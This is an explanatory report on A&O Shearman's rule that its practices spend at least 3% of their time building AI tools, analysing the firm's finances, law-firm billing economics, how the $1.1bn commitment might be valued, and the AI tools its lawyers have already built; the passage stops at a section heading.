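# A&amp;O Shearman's rule that 3% of lawyers' time goes to building AI tools

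## The firm, the billable hour and how partners are paid

On 5 November 2026 the international law firm A&O Shearman announced that each of its practices (groups of lawyers in one area of law, such as antitrust or loan finance) must spend at least 3% of its time building AI tools and services for that area. The firm values its commitment to AI at $1.1bn over five years, most of it in lawyers' time, according to Chronicle.lu's *A&O Shearman Announces €1bn AI Investment* (2026).

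A law firm sells its lawyers' time, usually by the hour, and its owners, the partners, share what remains after costs. The firm cannot sell clients the hours its lawyers spend building software, so the 3% rule is primarily a decision about the partners' own income.

### The firm

A&O Shearman was formed on 1 May 2024, when Allen & Overy of London merged with Shearman & Sterling of New York. Allen & Overy, one of the five leading London firms known as the "magic circle", was much the larger of the two. Bloomberg Law reported that it had revenue of £2.2bn ($2.7bn) in its last year before the merger. The deal gave Allen & Overy a way into the lucrative American market. Shearman & Sterling had lost key lawyers, and its earlier merger talks with other firms had failed. Bloomberg Government's *A&O Shearman to Cut 10% of Partners, Close South Africa Post* (2024) called the deal a lifeline for Shearman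 & Sterling.

The Law Gazette, a trade paper for solicitors, reported that the new firm had 3,950 lawyers and 800 partners in 48 offices. About 18 months after the merger, Adam Hakki, one of the firm's three leaders, cited 7,000 people, 4,000 of them lawyers, in A&O Shearman's *We're delivering on our ambition*. This suggests the firm's size has changed little, but Hakki was describing what the merger had brought together, so he may have been repeating the opening figure rather than giving a new count.

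In September 2024, four months after the merger, the firm said it would cut its partnership by about 10%, or 80 people, by the end of its financial year in April 2025. It gave overlapping capabilities as one reason and said it wanted to concentrate on areas where it expected growth. It also decided to close its Johannesburg office, which had around 80 lawyers and staff, and a consulting business of around 30 people. A source familiar with the matter told Global Legal Post, for its article *A&O Shearman to axe 10% of partnership and close Johannesburg office*, that there was no plan for wider redundancies.

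Well over 80 partners left. ABA Journal's *59 partners leave A&O Shearman outside Asia* cited Law.com's count of 59 departures outside Asia and 15 in Asia since the decision. Legal Business later counted 130 exits since the merger, 55 of them in the United States. These totals don't separate partners the firm pushed out from those rivals hired away, and they leave out new partners. In the year to April 2026 alone, the firm promoted 33 lawyers to partner and hired 24 partners from elsewhere.

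### How a large law firm earns money

The basic unit of the business is the billable hour, an hour of work that a lawyer records and the firm charges to a client. Lawyers record their time on each matter throughout the day. To produce the bill, the firm multiplies each lawyer's hours by that lawyer's rate, which rises with seniority.

Most of the lawyers are associates, qualified lawyers on a salary who are not partners. Firms commonly set each associate a target number of billable hours for the year, and often make a bonus depend on reaching it. Firms use the target to make sure that associates bring in more than they cost. Associates also learn from it which work counts. Reading up on a new statute, training a junior colleague or testing software may be useful to the firm, but the time doesn't count towards the target unless the firm gives credit for it.

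The main alternative to hourly billing is the fixed fee, a price that firm and client agree for a piece of work, however many hours it takes. The firm keeps the savings if the work goes quickly and bears the loss if it takes too long. LawFuel's *A&O Shearman’s $1.1bn AI Bet Is Paid Mostly in Billable Hours* (2026) reports that A&O Shearman's income from fixed fees has grown 15% in two years, but that the firm still bills most of its fees by the hour.

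The firm pays salaries, rent, insurance, technology and other costs out of this income. The rest is profit, which belongs to the equity partners, who are part-owners of the firm and take a share of the profit instead of a salary. Many firms also have salaried partners, who have the title but get fixed pay, which counts as a cost. The usual measure of a large firm's success is profit per equity partner (PEP). It is an average, so some partners get much more and others much less. Firms watch it closely because a partner who could earn more elsewhere may leave and take clients with them.

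A&O Shearman does not break down its costs when it announces its results, but the accounts of Freshfields, another magic circle firm, give an idea of the proportions. The Law Gazette reported that Freshfields had income of £2.25bn in the year to April 2025 and paid its staff £1.206bn, about 54% of that income. Its pre-tax profit was £656.8m, or 29%, which leaves roughly 17% for all other costs. The firm had £648m to divide among the 296 members who own it, or about £2.2m each.

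Since the merger, A&O Shearman has changed how it divides its profit. Before it, Allen & Overy had around 470 equity partners and 130 salaried ones, and Shearman & Sterling had around 95 and 70, according to Global Legal Post's *A&O Shearman ‘moving to all-equity partnership’*. The merged firm chose to make every partner an equity partner, while several leading American firms were adding a salaried tier. It places partners on three levels, "entry", "core" and "super", the last for its best performers. This is a modified form of lockstep, the traditional system in which a partner's share rises with years of service. A spokesperson quoted by Zaretsky said the design was meant to keep the firm flexible enough to compete for top talent while rewarding teamwork.

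The whole firm also has a single profit pool, so a partner in Paris shares in the fees that the New York office earns and in the loss when lawyers there do unbilled work.

### Why an unbilled hour costs the partners money

An imaginary firm with ten equity partners bills $40m a year and spends $22m on salaries, rent and other costs. The partners divide the remaining $18m, so PEP is $1.8m. If an associate billed at $600 an hour spends 50 hours on a project that no client pays for, the firm bills $30,000 less that year. Its costs stay the same, because it still pays the associate's salary and the rent. Profit therefore falls by $30,000, or $3,000 for each partner.

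If lawyers across the firm bill 1% fewer hours, revenue drops by $400,000, to $39.6m. Costs stay at $22m, so profit also drops by $400,000, which is 2.2% of the original $18m. Partners' income therefore falls by a larger percentage than revenue does, and the difference is greater when the firm's profit margin is thinner.

Forgone revenue is the fees a firm would have earned had its lawyers spent the time on paying work. It is easy to overlook and hard to measure because it never appears in the accounts as an expense. The sum in the example is correct only if a client would have bought those 50 hours. The partners lost nothing if the associate would otherwise have been idle, or if the associate billed a full week and gave up free time at the weekend to do the project. On fixed-fee work, the client's price does not depend on the hours worked, so the firm loses money only if the project keeps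 the lawyer from taking on other work.

LawFuel calls the hours that A&O Shearman is diverting "real revenue forgone". That is true of a busy practice that bills by the hour, but less clearly true of a quiet one.

### The results for the year to April 2026

A&O Shearman last reported its finances on 16 July 2026, less than four months before it announced the rule. The table compares the firm's figures for the year to 30 April 2026 with those it reported a year earlier. The last two rows are calculated from the rounded figures.

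| | Year to April 2025 | Year to April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7bn | $3.7bn | flat |
| Profit before tax | $1.4bn | $1.6bn | up 14% |
| Profit per equity partner (PEP) | $2.6m | $2.9m | up 12% |
| Revenue per partner | no figure | no figure | up 11.3% |
| Costs (revenue minus profit) | about $2.3bn | about $2.1bn | down about 9% |
| Profit as a share of revenue | about 38% | about 43% | up about 5 points |

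Revenue looks slightly worse in sterling, the currency of the firm's statutory accounts, where it fell from £2.9bn to £2.8bn. Profit and profit per equity partner rose in both currencies.

Revenue was flat, so the extra profit can only have come from lower costs, which fell by a little under $0.2bn (14% of $1.4bn). Hervé Ekué, the global managing partner, credited how the firm had "streamlined our operation" and said clients were bringing it more of their most important work. The firm also pointed to a shift in its revenue towards complex cross-border matters and "AI-enabled services". A better mix of work can raise profit on flat revenue only if the firm spends less to earn the same fees. The firm said its lawyers were working more efficiently with AI but did not say how much this added to profit.

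Outsiders can see only part of the saving. The Johannesburg office and the consulting business employed about 110 people, under 2% of a workforce of 7,000 and far too few to account for a 9% fall in costs, even before counting the fees the firm lost with them. Szaniszlo, in *A&O Shearman partners see pay climb to £2.2 million as revenue stalls*, mentions reports that the firm had cut support roles in London earlier in 2026. The people who lost their jobs in the 2024 cuts were also eligible for severance. If the firm booked those payments in the year to April 2025, they lowered that year's profit and made the next year's rise look steeper.

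Szaniszlo attributes the higher profits largely to a smaller partnership, which by that account shrank from around 740 to about 710 over the year. That explanation depends on which partners left. Profit rises when a salaried partner leaves, because the firm saves a salary. Equity partners take a share of profit instead, so when one leaves, total profit stays the same, or falls if clients follow, and the remaining partners split it fewer ways. Fewer equity partners would explain a rise in PEP but not the 14% rise in profit.

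The number of equity partners does not seem to have fallen. Profit rose 14%, while profit per equity partner (PEP) rose 12%. Dividing profit by PEP gives about 540 equity partners in the first year and 550 in the second, so the rise in PEP came from higher profit.

These numbers don't fit easily with the others. Revenue per partner rose 11.3% while revenue stayed flat, which would mean about 10% fewer partners, but Szaniszlo's counts show a drop of 4%. If all of the roughly 710 partners counted equally as equity partners, a profit of $1.6bn would come to about $2.25m each, not $2.9m. The firm may leave some partners, such as those at the entry level, out of the PEP calculation, or it may use the average number of partners over the year while others use the number at year-end. Neither year's results gave the number of equity partners. The change to an all-equity partnership could itself have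 raised profit a little without bringing in more money, because a salaried partner's pay is a cost, while an equity partner's is a share of profit. Nobody outside the firm can work out how much of the 14%, if any, this accounts for.

In sterling, PEP for the year was £2.2m. That only matches Allen & Overy's PEP in its last year before the merger, according to Global Legal Post's *A&O Shearman posts flat revenue as PEP returns to pre-merger levels*, and the one-off sale of the legal technology business aosphere to private investors had raised that earlier figure. But PEP at A&O Shearman and two of its London rivals was about £1m higher in 2025–26 than ten years before, the Law Gazette found.

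## What the 3% rule requires and how the time is organized

In autumn 2026 A&O Shearman's partners agreed to spend more than 5% of the firm's annual revenue on AI over the next five years, according to *A&O Shearman lawyers ordered to sacrifice billable hours to build AI tools* (Harris-Davison, 2026), an article in the London newspaper City AM. The firm announced the programme on 5 November. Most of the commitment is lawyers' time. Under the 3% rule, antitrust lawyers will build tools for antitrust work and loan finance lawyers will build them for loans.

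Law360's *A&O Shearman Pledges $1.1B To AI Buildout Led By Lawyers* describes the purpose as transforming how the firm delivers legal services. In its own statement, the firm adds that it also wants to change how it trains its people. Given that second purpose, time spent on a tool that fails isn't necessarily wasted, because the lawyers who built it will have learned what AI does well and badly in their field.

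### The firm's reasons

A&O Shearman has used generative AI since 2022. The firm says it tried several approaches over those four years and found that AI made the most difference when legal teams put their detailed knowledge of one type of work into a system that others in the same field could use.

A general chatbot can summarize a loan agreement, for example, but a loan finance team also knows which clauses lenders usually fight over and which compromises borrowers tend to accept. The team can write that knowledge into a tool as instructions, checklists and worked examples. A junior lawyer in another office can then use it without finding the right partner to ask.

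The argument is plausible, but the firm supported it with usage figures rather than results from its trials. Chronicle.lu reported that 96% of the firm's partners and 93% of its lawyers used its AI tools in September 2026. These figures don't show whether a tool built by antitrust lawyers does antitrust work better than a general one. The firm also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells some of its tools to clients and other law firms.

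Hervé Ekué, the global managing partner, gave a competitive reason. He expects the leading firm to be the one that combines excellent legal judgment with the speed and scale to apply it consistently anywhere in the world, and he wants A&O Shearman to be that firm. That is a reason to invest in AI, but it would apply equally to a firm that bought all its software or hired 200 programmers.

Before the firm announced the rule, David Wakeling, its global head of AI, explained why it preferred to use lawyers' time. In Legal IT Insider's *A&O Shearman partners with Harvey to launch practice-based workflow tools*, he said the firm did not want to imitate a Silicon Valley startup by hiring lots of engineers and data scientists. It would rely on partnerships with technology companies such as Harvey, which sells generative AI software for legal work. The firm would contribute its lawyers' expertise,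 which Wakeling thought technology companies could hardly match without a law firm as a partner. He also said the firm could now start expanding this work "on a decentralised basis". The 3% rule fits that plan. If legal expertise is scarce, the hours have to come from the lawyers in the practices who have it.

Before the rule, A&O Shearman's page *AI leadership practicing what we preach* already mentioned "a significant amount of lawyer time" spent on developing tools. On the same page, Francesca Bennetts, a London partner, describes three years of training lawyers and getting them to use generative AI in their daily work. The rule adds a minimum that applies to every practice, including those that have so far left tool-building to others.

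### How a practice finds the time

The rule applies to the practice as a whole, not to each lawyer. A partner could do no AI work for a year, and the practice would still comply if colleagues made up the total. The head of the practice decides who does the work, and can assign some people to it full time or spread it across associates and partners, who fit it around their client work. The firm tracks the hours.

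In a hypothetical practice of 100 lawyers who each record 1,700 billable hours a year, 3% of the total 170,000 hours is 5,100 hours. The head of the practice could take three lawyers off client work full-time to cover those hours, or have every lawyer spend 51 hours a year, about an hour a week.

Assigning the tool-building to three lawyers takes almost the same amount of time from client work as spreading it across the practice. If three lawyers stop client work to build tools and demand from paying clients stays the same, the other 97 must cover their 5,100 hours, about 53 extra hours each, or the practice must turn some work away.

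The two approaches differ much more in what the hours produce. Three full-time lawyers can follow a project from the first sketch to the finished tool, and they get better at it as they go. If learning the software takes each lawyer 10 hours, training the three uses 30 of the practice's 5,100 hours in the first year, whereas training all 100 lawyers uses 1,000, about a fifth of the total. A full-time team is also easier to protect, because nobody will pull its members onto an urgent deal unless the head allows it.

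But the three lose touch with clients. After two years away from live deals, a lawyer knows less about what the other side is asking for now, and the firm wants that knowledge in its tools. They may also worry about their careers, because lawyers usually become partners by winning and running client work. A head who needs every experienced lawyer on paying matters will be tempted to assign whoever is least busy, who may not have the most to contribute.

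Spreading the hours across many lawyers brings in the partners and senior associates who know the most, and they test the tools on problems they met that week. But an hour a week is very little time for building anything. Lawyers spend much of it remembering where the project stood, and it is the first thing a busy lawyer drops when a client calls. Someone also has to combine 100 people's suggestions into one tool. The firm may also forgo more in fees, because it charges more for a partner's hour than for an associate's.

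A sensible head would probably mix the two. One full-time lawyer would run the project and supply 1,700 hours, and the other 99 would contribute about 34 hours each. The head could instead ask only 20 volunteers for 255 hours each, about 15% of their year.

Small practices have less choice. In a practice of 20 lawyers, 3% comes to 1,020 hours a year, or 60% of one lawyer's time. The practice could give those hours to one lawyer as a part-time role or spread them among several, but a full-time builder would put it well above the 3% minimum.

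Senior lawyers and a central group of 30 people under Wakeling built the firm's first four tools with Harvey, Legal IT Insider reported. The firm has about 4,000 lawyers, so 3% of their time equals 120 people working full time, four times the size of the central group. If Wakeling's group has to help every practice with its projects, it could easily become the bottleneck.

Other firms' AI work resembles one approach or the other. In November 2025 Linklaters (2025), another magic circle firm, announced a team of 20 "AI Lawyers" to work with its practices around the world. Some were hired from outside, and others were experienced Linklaters lawyers who chose to add AI to their expertise. All were to attend a training "bootcamp". This is close to full-time assignment, except that the specialists serve the practices as a separate team. The Benelux firm Loyens & Loeff has spread the work more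 widely, with junior, mid-level and senior "AI Champions" from 14 departments who began by testing newly developed tools in live sessions. The programme shows that a firm can involve people at every level, but since testing takes less commitment than building, it doesn't show that they can produce finished tools in spare hours.

### Three per cent of what

Accounts of the announcement differ on what the 3% is a share of and whether it is a minimum. Chronicle.lu and LawFuel both report a requirement of at least 3% of a practice's "time". Peacock (2026), in *A&O Shearman announces new AI strategy, valued at $1.1bn over five years*, also refers to time but omits "at least", which would make 3% a fixed share. Harris-Davison writes that the firm expects each practice to spend at least 3% of its "billable hours". LawFuel uses a similar phrase, "fee-earning time", when discussing the cost.

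The base matters because lawyers also work many hours that they cannot bill. Suppose each lawyer in the invented practice works 2,200 hours a year and bills 1,700 of them. Three per cent of billable hours is 51 hours per lawyer, but 3% of all working time is 66. Counting all working time raises the practice's total requirement from 5,100 hours to 6,600, or by 29%.

The choice of base also determines how a change in demand affects the hours each lawyer would have to spend building AI tools. The table shows those hours, assuming for simplicity that the working year stays at 2,200 hours.

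| Year | Billable hours per lawyer | 3% of billable hours | 3% of all working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1,400 | 42 | 66 |
| Normal | 1,700 | 51 | 66 |
| Busy | 1,900 | 57 | 66 |

If the 3% is based on billable hours, a practice must spend the most time building tools when its lawyers are busiest, and less in a quiet year, when doing so would cost it few or no fees. A requirement based on all working time stays steady, so it is easier to plan for and better suited to a project lasting several years.

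When a practice head assigns lawyers to the work full time, it makes little difference whether the 3% is measured against billable hours or total working time. Three lawyers out of 100 are 3% of the practice either way. The choice matters mainly to practices that spread the work among more lawyers.

Since no client pays for this time, "billable hours" most naturally means hours that lawyers would otherwise have billed. If the requirement is instead a share of their "time", a practice could meet it partly from slack periods or from hours now spent on internal meetings, and the partners would lose less income. Accounts of the announcement more often use "time", so it is probably the safer wording, but it leaves open whether the firm counts all of a practice's working time or only the hours it could have billed.

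### Designing services with clients

Wakeling told City AM that the firm designs each AI solution with the client, and called its approach "open and transparent". He wants to talk to clients earlier about how AI can change "the work, the relationship and the economics".

For a bank that signs hundreds of similar loan agreements a year, such a conversation might start with which parts of the review could be automated and which a lawyer still has to check. The bank and the firm could then agree how quickly the bank gets its answers and what it pays for them. The practice would then build the tool to fit that agreement, which should reduce the risk that lawyers spend their 3% on tools nobody wants.

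It may also conflict with the firm's other aim of building systems that work across a whole area of law. A tool that fits one bank's forms and habits may need a lot of rework before another bank can use it. Lawyers also owe each client confidentiality, so they can't freely carry over what they learned from the first bank's documents. Practices will have to decide how much of each project belongs to the client and how much the firm can reuse.

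Client involvement also makes the time harder to count. A lawyer who meets a bank to discuss a new tool is both designing it and selling the firm's services. If the bank pays for the design work, the hour is billable, so it costs the partners nothing.

### What the firm has not made public

The firm has not given a start date for the 3% rule. If the five years began with the announcement, they end in November 2031. If they follow the firm's financial year, which starts in May, they could run until April 2032. It is also unclear whether a practice must reach 3% every year or may average it over the period. An average would let a practice delay building tools during a busy spell, or put off the work until the last two years.

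A practice head needs to know what counts as building, and that definition is not public either. Writing instructions for a contract-review tool and checking its answers presumably count, but attending an AI course or trying out Harvey on a live matter may not. Lawyers also remain responsible for all advice that involves AI, and internal committees oversee how the firm deploys it, so a new tool is likely to need a good deal of checking and approval. If the definition is broad, ordinary training and meetings could fill an hour a week, and a practice could comply without producing any tool. A narrow definition would make the 3% considerably harder to meet. Tracking the hours shows how long lawyers worked, but not whether they made anything useful.

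For associates, the most important undisclosed term is whether the hours count towards their individual targets, which LawFuel notes they will wonder about. In the invented practice, an associate with a target of 1,700 hours could bill 1,649 and build for 51 if both kinds of hours count. If only client hours count, the associate has to record 1,751 to reach the target. The firm would then lose few fees, because associates would build in what used to be their own time, and those who wanted a bonus would have good reason to avoid the work. Some firms give lawyers credit or pay for AI work, but A&O Shearman has not said whether it does under the 3% rule.

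The firm has not disclosed what happens to a practice that falls short. City AM's headline described the firm as "ordering" lawyers to give up billable hours, while the article used the softer "expected". The difference matters because A&O Shearman's partners share a single profit pool. A practice that keeps billing instead of building tools adds fees to the pool, and its partners still get their share of whatever the other practices' tools earn. If the firm judges practice heads mainly by fees, each has a reason to leave the building to others. The firm could counter that with a penalty, or by publishing each practice's hours internally so that partners can see who is behind.

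## How lawyers' time adds up to $1.1bn

Peacock describes the $1.1bn as a "total value" that comes mostly from lawyers' time, which Chronicle.lu contrasts with "direct financial expenditure". A&O Shearman has not published how much of the total is time and how much is cash, or how it values an hour. The cash presumably pays for software licences, computing and specialist staff, but the firm hasn't confirmed that.

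Outsiders can still estimate what 3% of the lawyers' time is worth, and so how much of the $1.1bn it could account for, but the estimate depends heavily on the price they assign to each hour.

### Starting from revenue

The simplest method assumes that 3% of lawyers' time brings in 3% of revenue. On revenue of $3.7bn, that is $111m a year, or $555m over five years if revenue stays flat. LawFuel reached the same total. The $555m is 50.5% of $1.1bn, barely enough to count as "most" of it.

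If revenue grows 5% a year after the first year, the five-year total increases slightly, to about $613m. The Global Legal Post's *US firms see revenue grow in 2025 driven by rising billing rates* cites a Wells Fargo survey in which revenue at the top 200 American firms rose 12.6% in 2025. A&O Shearman's revenue has been flat, but if it grew at that rate, the total would still be only about $714m. Revenue would have to grow about 35% every year for 3% of it to add up to $1.1bn.

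The whole commitment comes to $220m a year, or 5.9% of current revenue. That fits the "more than 5 per cent" that Harris-Davison reported. If revenue grew 5% a year, the share would average 5.4%, still above 5%.

If revenue stays flat, lawyers' time leaves $545m of the $1.1bn unexplained, or $109m a year. That would be a lot for a law firm to spend in cash. The ten largest British firms spend an average of 3.5% of their worldwide fee income on the running costs of IT, according to PwC's *Law Firm Survey 2025* (2025). At A&O Shearman, 3.5% would be about $130m a year, so $109m for AI alone would be more than four-fifths of a typical IT budget. The firm might be spending that much, especially if it is counting AI software it already pays for, but the gap is easier to explain if it values its lawyers' time at more than the average it earns from them.

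### Starting from hours

Suppose the firm's roughly 4,000 lawyers include the partners and each bills 1,700 hours a year. Together they bill 6.8 million hours. Of these, 3% is 204,000 hours, the work of about 120 full-time lawyers.

Dividing $111m by 204,000 hours gives $544 an hour. This is the firm's revenue per billed hour, so it would be the same if the rule required 1% or 10% of lawyers' time. It would be $617 if each lawyer billed 1,500 hours instead of the assumed 1,700, and $487 if each billed 1,900.

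If lawyers' time made up the full $220m a year, the firm would have to value each hour at about $1,080. The figure falls to $971 if time makes up nine-tenths of the commitment, and to $809 if it makes up three-quarters. Any value from about $540 to $1,080 is consistent with what the firm has said, provided that practices give exactly 3% of their billable hours.

Lawyers may give more than 3% of their time, because that is the minimum. The firm may also be counting a share of all working time. At 2,200 working hours a lawyer, 3% comes to 264,000 hours a year, and valuing those hours at $833 each would be enough to reach $1.1bn without any cash.

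### What comparable firms charge

The closest match for the $544 is PwC's hourly average for the British offices of the ten largest UK firms, which rose 10.5% in a year to £496 in 2025. Law360's *UK Firms' Fees On The Rise But AI Threatens Model, PwC Says* (2025) converts that to $666. PwC doesn't name the ten firms, but it says one had grown through an international combination, which fits A&O Shearman. According to the Law Gazette, PwC divides income by chargeable hours, so the average measures what firms earn per hour rather than the rates they quote.

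A&O Shearman's $544 an hour is 18% lower than $666. One reason may be that the firm also has offices in cheaper markets than London. The assumed 1,700 hours may also be too high. If the firm earned $666 an hour, its revenue would correspond to just under 1,400 billed hours per lawyer.

American rates are higher. *2026 Rate Reality* (2026) gives a blended rate (the average across junior and senior lawyers) of $678 at the firms ranked 51st to 100th in the United States and $955 at those ranked 26th to 50th. The highest published rates come from large bankruptcies, where firms must file their fees with the court. In early 2026, the lead lawyers for bankrupt companies charged a blended $1,481 (ION Analytics, *Debtor lead counsel rates rise 8% YoY in 1Q26*, 2026), and one partner at Latham & Watkins charged $3,050. Above the Law (2026) reported that Davis Polk, a New York firm, was billing $1,410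 an hour for second-year associates. A rate of $1,080 is low by comparison, but few clients pay bankruptcy rates for everyday work.

List prices for the magic circle are harder to find, because firms don't normally publish them. Jim Diamond, an independent specialist in legal costs who once worked for Allen & Overy, has collected them for years. In his 2022 figures, printed in the Law Gazette, newly qualified lawyers cost £450 to £600 an hour, lawyers with five years' experience £650 to £850, and partners £1,000 to £1,500. He has since put the top British rates at close to £1,600, according to Gazette.ie's *Hourly lawyer rates in Britain now at £1,600*.

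At these list prices, an average hour of a lawyer's time at A&O Shearman would cost about £750, or $1,000 at $1.34 to the pound. This is a rough estimate based on the middle of each price range, with 710 of the 4,000 lawyers counted as partners and the rest divided equally between the two junior groups.

| Rate | Per hour |
|---|---|
| A&O Shearman, if 3% of time is worth 3% of revenue | $544 |
| UK offices of the ten largest British firms, average earned, 2025 | $666 |
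| US firms ranked 51–100, blended, 2026 | $678 |
| US firms ranked 26–50, blended, 2026 | $955 |
| Magic circle list prices, estimated average, 2022 | about $1,000 |
| A&O Shearman, if time covers the whole $1.1bn | about $1,080 |
| Lead lawyers for bankrupt US companies, blended, early 2026 | $1,481 |

At $1,000 an hour, 3% of the firm's time comes to $204m a year, or $1.02bn over five years, leaving only $80m of the announced $1.1bn for cash. The close match is suggestive but could be a coincidence. The prices are four years old and come from London. New York rates would raise the average, and rates in the firm's cheaper offices would lower it.

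### Why firms collect less than the list price

PwC's *2026 Billing Rate & Associate Salary Survey (BRASS)* (2026) uses three measures of price, which fall from the standard rate to the worked rate and then the billed rate. The standard rate is the list price, from which clients negotiate. The worked rate is usually what remains after a client's negotiated discount, and the billed rate is what the firm puts on the invoice.

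Suppose a lawyer's standard rate is $1,000 an hour and a bank that sends the firm a lot of work has negotiated 15% off, making the worked rate $850. Before the bill goes out, the partner in charge removes some hours that a junior spent learning the subject, which brings the average down to $800 for each hour worked. The bank then disputes a few items and pays the equivalent of $770 an hour. The firm has collected 77% of its standard rate, a percentage known as its realization rate.

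Courts also cut rates when they decide how much of one side's legal bill someone else should pay. English courts start from official guidelines. For the heaviest commercial work in London, these run from £210 an hour for trainees to £579 for solicitors with more than eight years' experience, according to *Solicitors' guideline hourly rates*. In *Lime Technology Limited v Liverpool City Council*, one side claimed £1,345.50 an hour for a partner, and the judge said its rates were far from the guidelines. An American judge recently cut a partner's $3,000 rate to $1,600, though the firm still collected $22.67m, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw Billing Rates Hit $3,000 as Judge Pushes Back* (2026).

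A court's decision doesn't change what clients have agreed to pay their own lawyers, so these cases are weaker evidence than PwC's averages. But they do show how far a firm's list price can be from what a court considers reasonable.

### Three ways to value the same hour

A&O Shearman could value an hour of tool-building at its list price, at the fees the firm gives up, or at the lawyer's pay. The table applies each method to the same 204,000 hours a year, with prices and revenue held flat.

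| Method | Value of an hour | Total over five years | Share of $1.1bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | about $1,000 | $1.02bn | 93% |
| Fees forgone, if clients would have bought every hour | $544 | $555m | 50% |
| Fees forgone, if clients would have bought half the hours | $272 | $278m | 25% |
| Pay of lawyers who are not partners | $149 | $152m | 14% |

The list price is what the firm would charge a client for the same expertise before any discount, so it is a reasonable way to describe the size of the effort to clients. It overstates what the partners lose, because the firm would never have collected that much.

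Forgone revenue is closer to the partners' real loss. It can be written as

forgone revenue = hours × rate collected × share of the hours that clients would have bought

The last term makes the biggest difference and is the hardest to know. The firm loses no fees on an hour that no client would have bought. In the imaginary practice of 100 lawyers, 5,100 hours at $544 come to about $2.8m a year. If 40% of those hours would have gone unsold, the practice gives up only about $1.7m.

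Big firms seem to have more unsold hours than they used to. PwC found that chargeable hours had fallen and spare capacity had risen at British firms, particularly among senior lawyers. Senior lawyers also have the highest list prices, so the list price exaggerates the cost most for the people whose knowledge the firm wants in its tools. But using an unsold hour can still cost the firm money, because a partner might have used it to win a new client, and a practice needs some slack for deals that arrive without warning.

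The third method uses pay. The ten largest firms in PwC's figures spend 27.3% of their worldwide fee income on staff who do legal work for clients. If A&O Shearman spends the same proportion, 3% of that cost is about $30m a year. Magic circle firms pay newly qualified lawyers £150,000 a year, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US firms muscle Magic Circle firms off list of London’s highest-earning firms* (2026), or £88 for each of 1,700 billable hours. That is at most a fifth of the hourly list price in Diamond's 2022 figures.

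The $152m leaves out the partners' time. Treating the firm's whole $1.6bn annual profit as pay for the partners' work, and adding 3% of it each year, raises the five-year total to about $390m. That overstates the value of their hours, since some of the profit is their reward for owning the business. The firm would pay its associates' salaries even without the 3% rule, so the rule raises its spending only if it hires more people to cover the client work.

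### Whether the $1.1bn is an investment

Hervé Ekué called the commitment a "significant investment", and in the ordinary sense of the word he has a good case. The partners are giving up something now in the hope of earning more later, and a tool that works can be used repeatedly, unlike an hour of advice. A software company invests when it pays programmers to write a product, and the law firm's lawyers are doing similar work. If the lawyers are busy, the lost fees are as real a cost to the partners as a bill from a supplier.

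The objection is mainly to the $1.1bn figure. A company that builds its own software normally records what it paid the people who built it, not the income they could have earned on other projects. By that standard, the lawyers' time is worth about $152m, or up to $390m with the partners included. A reader who sees "$1.1bn investment" will probably imagine a budget, and may compare it with the cash that Kirkland & Ellis, an American firm, has promised for its own AI platform, although the two sums measure different things.

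Some of the 3% isn't new time, because the firm's lawyers were already building tools before the rule. If that work already took 1% of all lawyers' time, a figure chosen only for illustration, the rule would add another 2%. If revenue stayed flat, the extra time would be worth $370m over five years, compared with $555m for the full 3%.

Almost two-thirds of Britain's top 100 law firms have introduced AI, but fewer than one in ten report financial benefits, according to Law360's *UK Law Firms See AI Gains But Few Turn Them Into Profit*. Most of those firms have committed far less to AI than A&O Shearman, so their results are a reason for caution about its return but a weak guide to what that return will be.

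If a practice gives up 3% of its time to build AI tools, the tools need to save only about 3.1% of the remaining 97% for it to get through the same work as before. The top 100 firms in PwC's 2025 survey expected AI to save them 16% of their hours. But much of that saving could come from software that any firm can buy, and only the extra time saved by A&O Shearman's own tools should count as a benefit of the 3% rule. The partners also earn nothing from a saved hour unless the firm sells it to another client or had agreed a fixed fee for the work.

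It is therefore fair to call the lawyers' time an investment, but $1.1bn is a poor guide to its cost. On these assumptions, the partners are unlikely to give up much more than $600m in fees over five years, and could give up less than $300m if the lawyers would not have billed many of those hours anyway.

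## AI tools the firm's lawyers have already built

The partners will recover the fees they give up only if practices build tools that save lawyers time or that clients pay for. A&O Shearman already has several such tools, which are the best guide to what it expects from the 3% rule.

### From Harvey to ContractMatrix Vantage

The firm began with Harvey, a general legal assistant built by a software company of the same name. According to *A&O Shearman*, the company's account of its work with the firm, a limited number of lawyers first tried the assistant in a closed test environment, where they looked for useful tasks and for risks. The firm introduced it across its offices in December 2022. The company says it saves each member of staff two to three hours a week on routine tasks such as summaries, analysis and translation.

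Over a 46-week working year, that comes to 92 to 138 hours a person. A lawyer in the imaginary practice of 100 would spend only 51 or 66 hours a year building tools. Harvey has a product to sell and doesn't explain how it measured the saving. But even if the saving is smaller, a practice's own tool has to improve on software that any law firm can buy, which is hard to do.

In 2023 the firm developed ContractMatrix, a tool for drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts, with Harvey and Microsoft. When a lawyer wants to change a clause, the AI model bases its suggestion on a library of approved templates and past contracts, which makes it less likely to invent something. The suggestion appears as a tracked change for the lawyer to accept or reject. Clients who license ContractMatrix can use it with their own templates and policies.

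Microsoft's *How A&O Shearman is reshaping law with trailblazing AI tool*, published soon after the 2024 merger, reports that 1,900 of the firm's lawyers were using ContractMatrix and that it saved around seven hours, or about 30%, on the average contract review. Those figures imply that a review used to take more than 23 hours, so they probably describe long, complicated contracts. Harvey gives the same numbers but estimates the saving at "up to" seven hours.

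In April 2025 A&O Shearman and Harvey announced four agents, which are programs that break a task into steps, carry out the steps and combine the results. The agents cover antitrust filing analysis, cybersecurity, fund formation and loan review. David Wakeling said they did in minutes what had taken several hours, but the firm published no test results.

A&O Shearman's *AI leadership* describes two later additions to ContractMatrix. Analyze, launched in July 2025, checks documents against a playbook, a written list of the terms an organization wants and the compromises it will accept. ContractMatrix Vantage does more complex analysis across large collections of documents. The firm has used Vantage for a large American bank, with playbooks based on the bank's regulatory requirements, according to A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence*.

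Wakeling's central group helped build most of these products, but several offices, led by Luxembourg, developed the AI Classifier. It helps companies find out how strictly the European Union's AI Act regulates their systems. A company's business team answers a set of questions and gets a risk level, which would normally take lawyers hours to work out. The tool is modest, but it shows that offices outside the central group can lead and finish a project, as the 3% rule will require many more lawyers to do.

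### How lawyers make a loan review tool

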